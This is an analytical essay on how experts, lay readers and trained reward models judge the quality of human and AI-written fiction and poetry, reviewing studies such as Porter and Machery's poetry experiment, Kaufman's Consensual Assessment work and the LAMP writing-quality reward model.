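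Five scholars with doctorates in Spanish or Latin American literature rated six stories by human authors. Sixteen members of an online reading club rated six machine-written stories: three by ChatGPT-3.5 and three by a small GPT-2 model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 1,222 Spanish microfictions. The club members slightly preferred the ChatGPT stories. Because the scholars and the club members read different stories, we can't tell from their scores whether the two groups have different tastes.

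All six stories the scholars rated were written by people, so the ratings could not simply separate people from machines. This makes them more useful, though on a narrower question. The two stories by an established author ranked highest, averaging 3.0 and 3.1 across the ten scales, and Aleman Manzanarez and colleagues conclude that the scores follow the authors' experience. But a beginner's story averaged 2.9, while both stories by a writer with magazine and anthology credits scored lower. The scholars also disagreed a good deal. Their ratings of whether the established author's stories used language in an original way had standard deviations of 1.8 and 2.2, which are very large on a five-point scale. With six stories and five raters, the ranking could easily have been different.

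### One model for each reader

By 2025, research results seemed to conflict. General readers had sometimes preferred machine-written texts to human ones, while critics and professional writers had consistently preferred the human ones. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), two of whom had worked on *Pron vs Prompt*, suspected in *The Reader is the Metric* that most of the conflict came from differences between readers. They collected five public datasets, with 1,471 texts and 101 readers.

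| Texts | Human writers | Readers | Main cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122 film synopses of about 80 words | Contributors to public film databases and Wikipedia | 68 business students | Surface-focused |
| 1,056 stories from short prompts | Reddit users | 10 Mechanical Turk workers | Surface-focused |
| 65 comic stories on one premise | Writing students | 10 creative writing students | Mixed |
| 180 film synopses of about 600 words | Patricio Pron | 6 critics and scholars | Holistic |
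| 48 stories of 1,000–2,400 words | New Yorker authors | 7 writers, teachers and agents | Holistic |

The last column gives the result of their analysis. The differences in the second column may explain part of the conflict more simply, because the machine was compared with stronger human writing in some studies than in others. The business students preferred the machine's synopsis in about 58% of comparisons with plot summaries from sites such as Wikipedia. The critics preferred the machine to Pron, a celebrated novelist, in 13% of comparisons, and the New Yorker panel preferred it to some of the best-known authors alive in 2%. General readers might also have preferred Pron to GPT-4. The Mechanical Turk workers in the second row rated human stories above machine ones on every criterion, so lay readers do not always prefer the machine's writing.

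The researchers' own explanation starts from measurable features of a text. They calculated 17 for each story, including average sentence length, how deeply clauses nest inside one another, variety of vocabulary, how evenly the text spreads over its themes, how much its mood varies, and how predictable its words are to a language model. They then imagined a reader as someone who gives each feature a weight and adds up the results:

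utility of a text = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + … + (weight 17 × feature 17)

The reader prefers whichever text has the higher utility. The paper does not print any single reader's weights, so the ones in this example are invented, but the feature values are the real averages for the business students' synopses. To keep it short, suppose the reader cares about only two features. The depth of sentence structure averages 2.239 for the human synopses and 2.846 for the machine's, while the variation in mood averages 0.621 for the human ones and 0.478 for the machine's. If the reader gives each feature a weight of 0.5, then:

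human synopsis: 0.5 × 2.239 + 0.5 × 0.621 = 1.43

machine synopsis: 0.5 × 2.846 + 0.5 × 0.478 = 1.66

This reader prefers the machine's synopsis. A reader who gives sentence structure a weight of 0.1 and mood a weight of 0.9 would score the human synopsis 0.78 and the machine's 0.71, and so prefer the human one. Neither reader has made a mistake, and averaging their votes would produce a tie, which matches neither reader's preference. Marco and colleagues therefore object to treating differences between readers as noise around a shared standard.

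To estimate what real readers care about, they added up each reader's scores for each text and rescaled the totals so that the reader's least favourite text got 0 and the favourite got 1. They turned these totals into pairs of texts with one marked as preferred, much as in preference data. For each reader, they then trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, to predict the preferred text from the differences in features. A simpler method, close to the weighted sum above, predicted less well, which suggests that readers do not just add features up. They then measured how much each feature had contributed to each forest's decisions and used a program to sort the 101 sets of results into two clusters, without telling it who was an expert.

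Lay readers made up most of one cluster and experts most of the other. The researchers call readers in the mainly lay cluster surface-focused, because the most important features there were sentence length, depth of sentence structure, variety of vocabulary and ease of reading. They call readers in the mainly expert cluster holistic. The important features in that cluster were the spread of themes, the rhythm of sentences, the variety of rhetorical devices and changes in mood. Predictability mattered about equally in both clusters.

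These results show which features mattered to a reader, but not whether the reader liked or disliked them. To find out, the researchers looked at the average features of the texts each group tended to favour. The experts' favourites, for example, had a less cheerful tone and less similarity between neighbouring sentences. But the human-written texts in general had both properties, so the experts may have liked their favourites for some other reason.

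### Readers or datasets

If the two clusters are real types of reader, a larger crowd could not replace experts, and a developer who wants the experts' kind of writing should hire them. But no dataset in the analysis contains both lay readers and experts, so a difference between the clusters could come from what people read and how researchers questioned them.

A random forest can only use features that differ between the texts it is given. Variation in mood averages 0.908 in Pron's synopses and 0.360 in GPT-4's. In the business students' synopses, the averages are closer, at 0.621 for human texts and 0.478 for machine texts. The spread of themes shows the same pattern, at 0.883 for Pron and 0.566 for GPT-4, compared with 0.692 and 0.642 in the students' synopses. Someone who preferred Pron purely for his jokes would still seem to care about mood and themes, because those features predict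 which texts are his. An 80-word synopsis has hardly any room to develop mood or theme, so a literary critic reading it might also appear surface-focused.

The questionnaires also differed, so the two groups might have produced different profiles even if their tastes were identical. The business students rated synopses for readability and understandability, among other things, and the forest learned to predict a total that included those ratings, so it is not surprising that ease of reading mattered. The New Yorker panel answered 14 questions that other writers had composed, including ones about emotional balance, surprising turns and the use of metaphor.

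The groups of readers are also uneven in size, with 68 business students making up two-thirds of the sample and only 13 experts. In *Art or Artifice?*, each expert judged about 14 stories on average, so the forest for one expert had roughly as many features as stories to learn from. Turning 14 stories into 91 pairs gives the program more examples but adds no new stories.

Some of the evidence does suggest that the readers themselves differ. The two lay datasets have little in common, since one holds tiny film synopses and the other holds stories from Reddit prompts, yet their readers mostly fell into the same cluster. The readers of Pron's synopses and of the New Yorker stories also mostly shared a cluster, although their questionnaires were quite different. The creative writing students split between the clusters, even though they all answered the same questions about stories on a single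 premise. So the dataset does not entirely determine which cluster a reader falls into, although the split among the students cannot be a difference between experts and lay readers.

Marco and colleagues argue that the clusters are stable because they appear despite differences in prompts, models and annotators. But these differences coincide with expertise, since the experts read the longer texts by the more accomplished writers. The clusters may therefore partly reflect the datasets, and the researchers report no test within a single dataset that would rule this out. They acknowledge that their data are observational and cannot establish causes, and that the line between expert and non-expert is approximate. A direct test would have trained writers and general readers judge the same texts.

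## Poems judged by experts and novices, and what agreement among experts proves

In 1982, the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced the Consensual Assessment Technique, a method for measuring creativity. *Art or Artifice?* bases its expert panel on this method. Participants make something, such as a poem or a collage, and experts in that field rate how creative each one is. The experts work alone, use their own sense of what is creative, and do not have to explain their ratings. They rate the items against one another rather than against an outside standard. If the experts agree well enough, the researcher uses each item's average rating as the measure of its creativity.

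Researchers usually report this agreement as a reliability, which describes the average of the whole panel. According to Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, expert panels typically exceed 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and often reach the 0.90s. Reliability rises with the number of raters, as the Spearman–Brown formula describes:

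panel reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of raters and r is the average correlation between two of them. If r is 0.2, the average score from ten raters has a reliability of 0.71, and the average from fifty has a reliability of 0.93. A large panel can therefore produce a very steady average even when its members hardly agree.

### Ten poets and 106 students

Kaufman and his co-authors wanted to know whether novices could replace the experts. They collected poems from 205 students at two American universities, who each had ten minutes to write a "SciFaiku", a three-line poem of fewer than 17 syllables on a science fiction theme. Ten published poets then rated the poems for creativity from 1 to 6, and so did 106 other students, who took part for course credit.

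The students' average rating had a reliability of 0.94, higher than the poets' 0.83, but only because there were so many of them. By the formula, two poets correlated at about 0.33 on average and two students at about 0.12. For panels of ten, Kaufman and colleagues give 0.80 for the poets and 0.58 for the students. (The correction should have left the ten poets at 0.83, but this makes little difference.)

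The poets' and students' average ratings correlated at only 0.216, which is too low for noise to explain. Given the reliability of each panel's averages, two panels with the same standard would have correlated at about 0.88, and correcting for noise raises the actual figure only to about 0.24. So the students shared a standard that differed from the poets'. A developer who averages labels from a large crowd could likewise get a reliable score for something that experts do not value.

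The students also gave higher ratings, averaging 4.47 against the poets' 3.09, which Kaufman and colleagues attribute to the poets' higher standards. This comparison is less trustworthy than the correlation, which does not depend on how generous a group is overall. The instructions asked raters to spread the poems roughly evenly over the six levels, which would produce an average near 3.5 whatever their standards. The published results also give one poem an average student rating of 6.88, above the top of the scale.

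Novices come closer to experts in some other tests. When experts and novices rated student short stories, their average ratings correlated at 0.71, although the novices were again less consistent. Kaufman and colleagues also cite work in which gifted high school writers agreed well with one another and correlated significantly with experts in their ratings. Kaufman and Baer (2012) reviewed this literature in *Beyond New and Appropriate* and suggested "quasi-experts", people with some experience in a field, as a possible compromise. Kaufman and colleagues also suggest that creative writing teachers may judge beginners' poems better than award-winning poets would, because the teachers are used to reading beginners. By the same reasoning, an expert annotator who judges chatbot prose should have read a lot of it.

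### ChatGPT and the well-known poets

In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh published *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. They took five less famous poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary American poet Dorothea Lasky. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 write poems in the style of each poet and used the first five it produced, regardless of quality.

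Scimex's press summary, *Shakespeare or ChatGPT?*, reports 1,634 participants in the first experiment and 696 in the second. In the first, each person read five poems by one poet and five imitations, and guessed which were which. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) reports that they were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

In the second experiment, participants rated ten poems on 14 qualities. Porter and Machery told one group that a named poet had written each poem, told another that an AI program had, and told a third nothing about who wrote them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the data in *Beauty Is Human*. The 230 people in the third group rated the quality of the AI poems at an average of 5.30 on a seven-point scale, and the human poems at 4.18. Naming a poet instead of an AI program raised the ratings by 0.81 points.

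Porter and Machery think readers preferred the AI poems partly because they were easier to understand. A poem by ChatGPT conveys one mood or theme plainly, while a poem by Eliot rewards study that most participants had no time or desire to do. When participants in the first experiment explained their guesses, they complained that a poem "doesn't make sense" more often for human poems than for AI ones. They also seem to have expected to like human poetry better, and so took enjoying a poem as a sign that a human wrote it.

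The computer scientist Ernest Davis accepts this explanation but disputes the title. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, Davis (2024) argues that the AI poems are easy to recognise because they are so uniform. His rule attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhymed AABB or ABAB. The rule is right for about 88% of both the AI and the human poems. Davis devised it after seeing them, but it also correctly classifies 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology. He believes that participants would have done very well if they had first seen five labelled examples of each kind.

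Davis also points out that the participants had little experience of poetry. About 90% read it a few times a year or less, although Porter and Machery found that more experienced participants were no better at spotting the AI poems. Davis suspects that more accessible poets, such as Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker, would have scored higher. Four of the five Chaucer poems in the collection were in Middle English, so "doesn't make sense" was sometimes a reasonable response.

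The choice of poems weakens the rating result further. The human poems in that experiment were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, but the AI poems imitated five other poets. With only five poems on each side and no poet in common, the choice of poets could explain part of the gap.

In later tests, better-read participants judged who wrote a poem, not how good it was. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 people who knew English poetry recognised about 45% of AI poems. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates judged that humans had written 54% of the poems by established poets and 52% of the poems by a model. These results suggest that some literary education does not reliably help people to identify AI poems. They don't show whether experts would also have preferred ChatGPT's poems, because someone who can't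 tell who wrote a poem may still be able to tell whether it is good.

Davis is sure that they should not. He thinks it "close to being an objective truth" that a real Whitman poem is better than ChatGPT's imitation, though he accepts that a reader may reasonably prefer the imitation. This is one person's judgement, and agreement from a panel of poets would make it more persuasive only if such agreement were evidence of quality.

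### From agreement to quality

The argument for trusting such a panel has three premises. Experts agree about which works are better, even when they do not confer and do not know who wrote them. They agree too often for it to be luck. The most likely cause is a real difference between the works, which training has taught the experts to notice. If all three premises hold, expert judgement tracks quality.

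The weak premise is the one about what causes experts to agree. Raters in a consensual assessment work independently in that they do not talk to one another, but ten people who studied with the same teacher can rate poems separately and still agree because of what the teacher told them.

Non-experts also agree with one another. Kaufman and colleagues describe an early test in which 14 people who did not study art rated 20 collages with a reliability of 0.93. Marco and colleagues cite research that found consistent judgements of literary quality within each social or professional class of readers. If agreement proved that a group could recognise quality, it would prove it for both the 106 students and the ten poets. But the two groups' ratings barely correlated, so at most one group was right, unless they were judging different qualities.

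Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not guarantee validity, since experts may share inappropriate standards or misunderstand the instructions. They base the technique's validity on the idea that a field's experts are the final judges of what is creative in it, which makes the experts right by definition. That may be enough for a psychologist who needs a consistent measure, but a developer who hires experts for their evidence, in Coyne's sense, needs another reason to believe them.

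### Hume's judges and Bourdieu's reply

In his essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a large cask. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. The key proved that the two men had finer taste than other people.

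Hume believed that a good critic needs this kind of fine perception, good sense, practice, experience of comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice. He thought that few people have all of these, and that their joint verdict is the standard of taste. On this view, Porter and Machery's participants were not qualified to judge, because most of them rarely read poetry. Participants also rated the same poems differently depending on who they thought had written them, which illustrates why Hume wanted critics to be free of prejudice.

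A poem has nothing like the key in the cask or a translation's source text to settle disputes, so Hume relied on the test of time. Homer had pleased readers in ancient Athens and Rome and still pleased readers in Paris and London, where customs and beliefs were completely different. A local prejudice would not have lasted so long. Hume allowed for innocent differences in taste, such as those between young and old readers, which no critic could settle.

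The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu offered a different explanation of why cultivated people agree. In *Distinction* (1979), he used surveys of over a thousand people in France to show that taste in music, art and even food varied with education and social class. People with more schooling were more likely to choose Bach's *The Well-Tempered Clavier*, while manual workers were more likely to choose *The Blue Danube*. Bourdieu argued that families and schools teach people to attend to form rather than to subject or usefulness. People who learn this early feel it as natural good taste, and it sets them apart from those who didn't. Two people with this training can agree about a poem because they had the same upbringing.

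Bourdieu's argument makes agreement among experts much weaker evidence of skill, because experts would agree whether they had learned a skill or a convention. Suppose a skilled panel would reach a certain level of agreement 90% of the time, and a panel that merely shared a convention would reach it 80% of the time. Someone who started out thinking the two explanations equally likely should then raise the probability of skill only from 50% to 53% after seeing that agreement. The argument does not show that the experts are wrong, since training can also teach people to perceive something real, as when piano tuners learn to hear that a string is out of tune.

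Both arguments apply to a panel recruited from a few American MFA programmes in creative writing. Its members meet Hume's requirements for practice and comparison better than most people, since they spend years reading and criticising drafts. Hiding the authors' names removes one source of prejudice. But Hume wanted a verdict that held across countries and periods. These readers come from one country and one generation, and often had the same teachers and reading lists. Graduates of a workshop that prizes restraint and subtext will agree that both are good. Other workshop-trained writers may then write the questionnaire, as writers and teachers did for *Art or Artifice?*.

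Adding more graduates of the same programmes to a panel of judges would not help much. If the errors of any two judges correlate at 0.3, a panel of 30 gives only about as much information as three judges whose errors are unrelated. The ten poets in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment had all answered a notice on a website for alumni of one poetry workshop, so shared training may explain part of their higher agreement.

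### When general readers disagree

Low agreement among general readers doesn't prove that they have no taste worth recording, either. Suppose half of a group always prefers poem A and the other half always prefers poem B. Two readers chosen at random agree about half the time, so kappa is about 0. Kappa is also about 0 if nobody has a preference and everyone guesses. In both cases, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the two poems roughly equal scores. Researchers could distinguish the cases by asking the same readers again a month later. Readers with real preferences would repeat their choices, while about half of those who had guessed would switch.

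Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should run such checks before they train on human judgements. They borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research for an answer from someone who has no real opinion. They distinguish it from a constructed preference, which the person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant, and from an error caused by the task, such as a misreading. A genuine preference should stay consistent when the person sees the same item at a later date, the same content in different words, the same options in a different order, and different items that raise the same issue.

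Ghafouri and colleagues applied parts of this to two public datasets. In PRISM, which holds people's ratings of chatbot replies, they found 683 cases in which one person rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The exchanges were exactly the same in 44 of those 136 cases, of which the researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

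Non-attitudes made up 57% of the contradictions, not 57% of all ratings. This figure partly reflects the researchers' own view of what people can have opinions about. They counted contradictory ratings of a greeting as non-attitudes because a greeting offers no plausible basis for a preference.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, holds ratings of how harmful prompts are. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Less consistent annotators also tended to rate prompts as less harmful, and removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. So unstable answers do not always cancel out. A similar problem would arise in judgements of prose if readers with no real opinion tended to pick the longer text.

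Neither dataset is about literary taste, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences between two concrete outputs. Kaufman and colleagues' students cannot all have been guessing, because random ratings would not have produced a steady average. But each student gave each poem only one final score, so nobody can tell how much of their disagreement came from personal taste and how much from indifference.

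Consistency tests also fail to detect people who answer a different question from the one the researcher meant. A reader who always takes "good" to mean "easy to follow" will pass every test. Some of Porter and Machery's participants may have done this, and if so, their ratings are good evidence of which poems they found easy.

### Separating skill from schooling

A sensible start would be to have expert poets rate the same poems again after a month. If they reverse many of their verdicts, their ratings reflect neither a skill nor a firm convention. Stable verdicts would rule out guessing, but they would not distinguish skill from a well-taught convention, since either could produce them.

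Agreement between people with different training would be more informative. In Amabile's first test of the technique, artists' ratings of children's collages correlated at 0.65 with those of art teachers and at 0.44 with those of psychologists. Kaufman and colleagues also cite studies from the 1960s onwards in which expert judges of art agreed across cultures. This is some evidence that the agreement doesn't come purely from local convention, although art education has also spread internationally, and pictures, unlike prose, need no translation. For prose, a developer could compare MFA graduates with magazine editors, self-taught novelists, and critics trained in India or Nigeria. If these experts share a skill, they should agree across traditions more than general readers from the same places do.

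Hume's test of time suggests a third kind of evidence. Experts could rate unfamiliar work without knowing who wrote it, and researchers could check whether the experts' favourites later gained a lasting reputation. But experts also help to make reputations, by awarding prizes and choosing what students read, so a correct prediction would be stronger evidence if the work also lasted among readers whom those experts did not influence.

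The critic I. A. Richards ran a related experiment in the 1920s. Davis describes it through George Orwell's account. Richards gave students 13 poems without the authors' names. Many praised a bombastic poem by Alfred Noyes, while a sonnet by John Donne, whose reputation was then at its height, got a cold reception. Orwell concluded that many people who love poetry cannot tell good from bad. Hume might have said that the students needed more practice, and Bourdieu that they had not yet learned which poems to admire. To decide between these explanations, Richards would have needed to test experienced critics who did not already know the poems.

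A developer can test its annotators on old and obscure human work whose later reputation they don't know, and compare their choices with those of general readers. This avoids waiting decades to see whether a chatbot's paragraph becomes a classic.

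## A reward model trained on professional writers' edits

A developer learns little from asking experts to choose between two outputs when both have the same faults. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) instead asked professional writers to fix AI-written paragraphs. The researchers published the paragraphs before and after editing as LAMP (Language model Authored, Manually Polished), and later used this dataset to train a reward model.

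### Eighteen writers and their corrections

The researchers started with about 1,200 published paragraphs, mostly New Yorker fiction, with some travel and food writing, personal essays and advice columns. GPT-4o turned each paragraph into a writing instruction. The researchers kept 1,057 instructions, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B each responded to about a third of them. The researchers prompted the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language and to aim for subtext. The responses averaged 205 words.

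Eight writers with MFA training first edited 25 responses each and described every fault in their own words. Two of the researchers merged the resulting 50 labels into seven categories, each raised by at least four writers: clichés, unnecessary exposition, purple prose, poor sentence structure, lack of specific detail, awkward wording and inconsistent tense.

Eighteen writers then edited the full set using these categories. All held or were studying for an MFA, and they included magazine editors, teachers and a screenwriter. They earned $100 for each batch of 25 paragraphs, or about $4 per paragraph, and a batch took about three hours. Five of the 18 edited more than half of the paragraphs, so the collection reflects their taste more than the others'.

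The writers made 8,035 edits, or about eight per paragraph. Awkward wording accounted for 28% of them, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. In one paragraph, a model compared a drunk friend's slurred words to a melody and wrote that the narrator and another friend exchanged a glance full of concern. The editor replaced this with short, plain sentences in which the friend drinks more, laughs louder and starts to slur. The narrator then realises that they will have to look after him, which implies the concern without naming it.

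The editor categorized that change as poor sentence structure, though it also removed a strained comparison and an explained emotion. Another writer might have chosen a different category. When three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, they agreed more on which passages had problems than on how to categorize them. The passages they marked overlapped at 0.57, where 1 is complete overlap, and at 0.23 when a match also required the same category.

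Each writer also scored every paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing it. One writer's median score for the unedited paragraphs was 7 and another's was 2, so Chakrabarty and colleagues rescaled the scores to give every writer the same average and spread.

Writers may score their own edits too highly, so the researchers also ran a blind ranking. Twelve of the 18 writers ranked three versions of paragraphs that other people had edited: the original draft, the writer's edit and a language model's edit. They put the writer's edit first 65% of the time and the draft last 60% of the time. The average ranks were about 1.5 for the writer's edit, 2.0 for the model's edit and 2.5 for the draft.

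The paper reports moderate agreement among the writers, with a Kendall's W of 0.505. Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, but three people ranking at random would average 0.33, so the writers agreed less than the figure suggests. If the researchers calculated W in the usual way, two writers ordered a given pair of versions the same way only about 60% of the time. The writers had also spent weeks removing these particular faults and were primed to notice them.

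### Training on pairs, scores or both

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained the Writing Quality Reward Model on LAMP. They count 1,282 before-and-after pairs, compared with 1,057 in the first paper. They used 1,000 for training, 67 for adjusting settings and 215 for testing. The most accurate versions use ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small language model that converts text into numbers and does not generate text. They trained ModernBERT-Large in three ways.

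The pairs version learns to pick the better of two paragraphs. Its training data includes each pair in both orders, which makes 2,000 examples, and the edited paragraph is always the correct answer. The scores version learns to predict the writer's score for a single paragraph, also from 2,000 examples. The combined version trains on all 4,000.

One paragraph in LAMP describes someone waiting in a car during a storm. Among other changes, the editor cut a clause in which the rhythm of the rain matched the narrator's heartbeat. The paragraph's score rose from 3.3 to 7.0. The pairs version learns only that the second text is better, just as it would if the score had risen by 0.1. The scores version has to predict both levels, and its penalty is the squared error:

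penalty = (predicted score − writer's score)²

If the model predicts 5 for both texts, the penalty is 2.89 for the draft and 4.00 for the edit. Training lowers one prediction and raises the other. These scores are meant to be comparable across paragraphs, unlike Bradley–Terry scores, which have an arbitrary zero for each prompt.

The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model that generates its verdict as text. They tested every version on the Writing Quality Benchmark, which combines five datasets of paired texts. The accuracy figures are unweighted averages over the five datasets, and guessing would give 50%.

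| Training data | ModernBERT | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs only | 67.7% | 57.6% |
| Scores only | 73.4% | 47.9% |
| Pairs and scores | 74.3% | 60.6% |

The combination did best with both models, but the evidence that training on scores works better than training on pairs is weak. ModernBERT did 5.7 points better with scores than with pairs, and 5.3 of those points come from one dataset, which has only 72 distinct pairs of stories from *Art or Artifice?*. The stories are much longer than the paragraphs in LAMP, and the pairs version has to process two at once, which may have hurt its accuracy. With Llama, the scores version did worse than the pairs version and no better than guessing. Llama could give only whole-number scores, and the researchers settled ties at random, which may partly explain the result.

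*UniCreative* (2026), a paper on training models for creative writing, prefers comparisons to scores because a score such as 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without a fixed reference. LAMP reduces this problem because the same writer scored both versions of a paragraph and the researchers rescaled each writer's scores. ModernBERT's results suggest that scores collected this way are worth keeping.

Llama improved much more when its training examples came with explanations of why the edits were improvements. Two professional writers wrote five sample explanations, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote similar ones for the rest of the data. Adding these to the input during training raised the pairs version of Llama from 57.6% to 70.2%. The best Llama version therefore learned partly from a language model's explanations of the edits.

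### Where the benchmark's labels come from

The five datasets differ in whose verdict counts as correct.

| Dataset | Texts compared | Distinct pairs | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Published authors' paragraphs and AI versions | 560 | Assumption that the author's is better |
| Art or Artifice | New Yorker stories and AI stories | 72 | Majority of three experts |
| LAMP test | AI drafts, AI edits and writers' edits | 603 | Majority of three writers |
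| Style Mimic | Famous authors' paragraphs and imitations by MFA students | 150 | Assumption that the author's is better |
| LM Arena | Two AI responses | 1,959 | Votes by users of a public website |

Chakrabarty and colleagues list experts as the annotators of the first four datasets. But their appendix shows that the labels in two of these, Synthetic Mirror and Style Mimic, were assumed. Those two datasets supply just over half of the pairs attributed to experts.

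For Synthetic Mirror, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote paragraphs from summaries of New Yorker fiction by authors such as Alice Munro and Jhumpa Lahiri. The original is labelled the better paragraph because of its author's reputation, not because a reader compared the two. That assumption is reasonable for Munro and GPT-4o, but riskier in Style Mimic, where 28 MFA students imitated authors such as Joan Didion and Haruki Murakami. A student may occasionally have written the better paragraph, and a judge who recognised this would lose marks.

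### Taste or AI detection

The researchers compared their reward model with several other systems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 served as LLM judges, which are language models used instead of people to compare texts. Skywork is a general-purpose reward model, and Pangram is a commercial program for detecting AI-written text. The researchers counted the text that Pangram rated less AI-like as its choice.

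| System | Synthetic Mirror | Art or Artifice | LAMP test | Style Mimic | LM Arena | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Quality Reward Model (pairs and scores) | 99.8% | 80.6% | 72.6% | 67.3% | 51.0% | 74.3% |
| Pangram | 100.0% | 72.6% | 56.5% | 47.3% | 48.4% | 65.0% |
| o3 | 67.7% | 85.4% | 41.4% | 67.5% | 59.6% | 64.3% |
| Skywork | 90.3% | 68.1% | 54.2% | 34.0% | 55.8% | 60.5% |
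| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 56.2% | 37.8% | 47.7% | 55.4% | 40.9% |

GPT-4o's 7.5% on Synthetic Mirror is far below what guessing would produce. It consistently distinguished the two kinds of text and chose the AI version more than nine times in ten. Reversing all its verdicts would have given it 59.1% overall, almost as good as Skywork. Collecting more votes would not correct a shared bias like this. In one of the paper's examples, a language model chooses its own version of a restaurant scene over Annie Ernaux's original, describing the original as too literal.

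The trained model beats o3 by ten points overall, but o3 scores higher on three of the five datasets. On one of them, Style Mimic, the gap is only 0.2 points. The trained model's lead comes from Synthetic Mirror, whose labels are assumptions, and the LAMP test, whose paragraphs closely resemble the model's training data. Its advantage on unfamiliar material is therefore doubtful, though this doesn't make it a poor judge.

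The reward model's success on Synthetic Mirror may have little to do with taste. Pangram, an AI detector that does not measure quality, got every pair in that dataset right and scored slightly higher than o3 overall. Half of the pairs in *Art or Artifice?* also compare a human story with a machine-written one, although the appendix puts the share at 25%. A perfect AI detector that guessed on the other half would score about 75%, and Pangram scored 72.6%. The reward model scored 80.6%. If it got all the human–machine pairs right, it also got 22 of the 36 machine–machine pairs right, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in eight.

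A reward model could fit the LAMP labels by learning to recognise human wording, because the better paragraph in every pair is the one that a human has worked on. Detecting AI text also overlaps with judging quality. Chakrabarty and colleagues found the word "unspoken" in about 15% of the AI paragraphs, along with stock phrases about thick air and darting eyes that were rare or absent in the published originals. Many of these phrases are clichés that an editor would cut, and they would also help a detector identify AI text.

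Some evidence suggests that the reward model learned more than how to detect AI text. Style Mimic contains only human writing, so detecting AI text should not help there, yet the reward model scored 67.3% while Pangram, an AI-text detector, scored 47.3%. In the LAMP test, where a language model wrote every original draft, the reward model led Pangram by 16 points. The researchers also returned some edited LAMP paragraphs to their original drafts and restored the writers' changes one by one. The median score rose by 0.2 with each change, even though the model had trained only on untouched drafts and finished edits. But the increasing amount of human wording could also explain this rise.

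A later version is more exposed to this problem. To teach the model about good human prose, Chakrabarty and colleagues added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, giving them all a score of 10, and 80 published paragraphs by MFA students, giving them all 7.5. The retrained model then gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9 and MFA students' imitations 8.6, while the best language models reached about 7.0 even when given detailed summaries. The paper concludes that language models are far behind trained writers. That may be true, but all the wholly human text in the training data had high scores, so a model that merely recognised human prose would have produced the same ranking.

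The reward model scored 51.0% on LM Arena, where Pangram's ability to detect AI text doesn't help either because both texts come from machines. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that crowd votes are broader and noisier than expert judgements. Noise cannot fully explain the score, since o3 predicted 59.6% of the votes, far above chance for nearly 2,000 pairs. The voters shared some preferences that the reward model did not learn to predict from writers' edits. The voters and writers may differ in taste, but the model may also have struggled with unfamiliar text, since the responses run to 2,000 words and cover many kinds of request.

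The LLM judges in this test are out of date. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) covers successors such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The older judges' scores are still evidence that a general-purpose model can be strongly biased towards AI prose, but not that current models are.

### Nine writers test the scores

The most useful test of the reward model compared only AI-written texts. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on the full record of the LAMP edits to list a draft's weak spots, write replacements and insert them. The two original models then wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, and the fine-tuned versions edited each draft 20 times. The reward model scored every edited version, and the researchers dropped those that scored below their draft.

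Nine professional writers from American MFA programmes ranked three versions of each text without knowing which was which. Three writers judged each set. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were:

| Version | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Edit with the highest reward score | 1.58 |
| Edit picked at random from those left | 2.09 |
| Unedited draft | 2.26 |

A random edit improved the rank by only 0.17, and using the reward model to choose the edit improved it by a further 0.51, so the selection helped more than the editing alone. None of the texts had a human author, so the model cannot have succeeded by detecting one. It may still have favoured the edits that sounded least like a machine, but that might be acceptable to a developer if professional writers prefer those edits.

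In one set, a narrator recalls giving a first novel to their father. The draft, which scored 3.30, ends by comparing the father's faith to a compass. A random edit kept the comparison and scored 4.43. The highest-scoring edit, at 6.84, is much shorter and ends with the narrator still hearing the father's voice. The writers ranked the three versions in the same order as the scores.

The writers and the reward model agreed on 66% of comparisons overall, and on 72.2% when the scores differed by more than a point. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, and 80% of the time when it was over three points. The scores are good for rejecting weak versions but nearly useless for choosing between two with similar scores. Writers also disagree with each other about close cases. LAMP's own rankers agreed roughly 60% of the time,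 which suggests that no single score could match every writer much more often, although those rankers were judging different texts.

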